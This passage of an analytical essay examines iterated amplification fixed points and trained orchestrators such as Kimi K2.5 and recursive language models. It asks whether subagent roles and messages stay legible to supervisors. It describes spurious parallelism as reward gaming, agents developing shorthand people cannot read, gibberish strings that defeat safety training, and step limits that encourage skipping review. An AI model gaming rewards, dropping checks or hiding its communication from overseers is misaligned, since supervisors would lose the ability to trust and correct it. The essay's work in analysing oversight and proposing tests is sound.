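Iterated amplification raises the same conflict in a more complicated form, because it trains a model to predict what a person would say after consulting that same model. The model's output therefore affects the answer it is trained to predict. Training can converge to any model M for which M = Amp(M), where Amp(M) is the person answering with M's help, and more than one such model may exist.

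For example, suppose a person asks three copies whether folic acid in flour is safe and goes with the majority. If each copy independently says yes with probability q, the person says yes with probability

3q² − 2q³.

This equals q when q is 0, ½ or 1, so all three are self-consistent, but ½ is unstable. If the copies start at 60%, the person will say yes about 65% of the time, the next round of training raises this to about 72%, and the answer eventually becomes a certain yes. If they start at 40%, it becomes a certain no. Neither result depends on whether folic acid is safe.

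A person who used some of their own knowledge would do better. Suppose the person consults one copy and adopts its answer 90% of the time, and otherwise reads the evidence and says yes with probability 70%. The only self-consistent probability of yes is then q = 70%, the same as in the person's own reading. But if the person always adopts the copy's answer, every value of q is self-consistent. A commenter raised this problem about HCH, Christiano's limiting case of a person consulting copies of themselves.

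A predictive model might skip the training rounds and directly predict what the process would produce. If several outcomes are possible, it would have to predict one of them, and the easiest to predict might not be the best. One reply is that if people would have been willing to run the whole process and trust its result, an accurate prediction of that result should be just as trustworthy.

I think this reply is right if two conditions hold. The procedure has to be safe, including the starting point that determines which outcome it reaches. The model also has to be predicting that procedure, but a prompt can only show a document presented as a report of its result. Running the procedure also lets people inspect the intermediate answers and stop if something looks wrong.

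### Training a model to direct other copies

In the systems above, a person designs the roles, but developers have also begun to train models to divide up the work themselves. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that can act as an orchestrator, creating subagents and giving them tasks to do in parallel. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other industrial system whose developer had publicly disclosed using reinforcement learning to train the orchestrator. It lists reported maximums of 100 subagents for K2.5 and 300 for its successor, K2.6.

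According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, AI, rather than humans, designs the organisation. *SwarmBench* (2026) lists what an orchestrator chooses for each subagent: a role description, a model, tools, and a prompt with the subtask. A supervisor can, in principle, read all four.

Moonshot didn't train the whole system together. It kept the subagents fixed and trained only the orchestrator, because a shared reward for the final result says little about which agent deserves the credit. A right answer doesn't show that every subagent worked properly, and a wrong one doesn't show that they all failed. Moonshot also wanted to avoid unstable training. The orchestrator's reward was

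λ₁ × (reward for creating subagents) + λ₂ × (rate of finished subtasks) + (reward for the final result).

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because otherwise it can default to doing everything itself. But this reward can lead to what Moonshot calls spurious parallelism, where the orchestrator creates many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task. The second term is meant to prevent this. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training only the final result counted.

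On broad searches, the swarm scored 79.0% on a combined measure of completeness and accuracy, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) give a model a different way to delegate. They store a long text outside the model's input, and the model writes code to examine pieces of it and call itself, or a smaller model, on each piece. They tested this on questions that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a list, with GPT-5 directing the work and GPT-5-mini answering most of the calls. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 43.9 when it could write code but not delegate, 58.0 with one level of delegation, and 76.0 with up to three.

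Deeper delegation didn't always help. On questions about large collections of code, three levels of delegation scored 58, the same as no delegation. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the main experiments with two other models, reports redundant calls, broken output formats and long delays.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on 1,000 selected records of a larger model working this way, which improved the small model's results by a median of 28%. Like Moonshot, they focused on the model that delegates, because they considered answering a subquestion to be much like any other reasoning task.

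### Do the roles and messages keep their meaning?

When only the final result earns a reward, a subagent called "fact-checker" doesn't have to check facts. The orchestrator might keep using the label because it happens to produce longer answers, or because it makes no difference. Spurious parallelism is a mild case of this, since a supervisor who counted the subagents would see a division of labour that didn't exist. But it arises from rewarding delegation directly, so it doesn't show how rewarding the final result affects messages.

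Keeping the subagents fixed probably helps keep the orchestrator's messages readable. The orchestrator has to write instructions that work on a model it can't change, and that model learned to follow ordinary language. If developers trained both sides together, as MuZero's developers did with its networks, the agents could develop a shorthand that people can't read. Moonshot fixed its subagents to make training easier, so a developer who solved those training problems would have little reason to keep subagents fixed. Near-gibberish strings can defeat safety training, which shows that even a fixed subagent may respond to wording that means nothing to a human reader.

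Delegating through code lets a supervisor see how the model divided the whole task, for example by reading a loop that sends each of 400 claims to a separate call. The loop doesn't show whether the answers are sound, and a loop that compared every pair of claims would make 79,800 calls. In a related design, described in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), each call returns only its answer to the caller. The complete record also includes the reasoning behind the answer, so a supervisor can read it even though the caller didn't see it.

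The way developers count steps can also discourage checking. *Kimi K2.5* limits "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 20, the stage counts as 21. A reviewer that then takes eight steps to check their work adds nine, because the orchestrator takes another step. Unless the review improves the final score, training encourages the orchestrator to leave it out.

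Developers could test whether messages mean what they seem to. They could reword an instruction without changing its meaning, or give it to a different model or a person, and see whether the result is about the same. They could also remove the fact-checker and see whether more false claims get through. If rewording an instruction ruins the result, or removing the checker changes nothing, the supervisor shouldn't rely on the labels.
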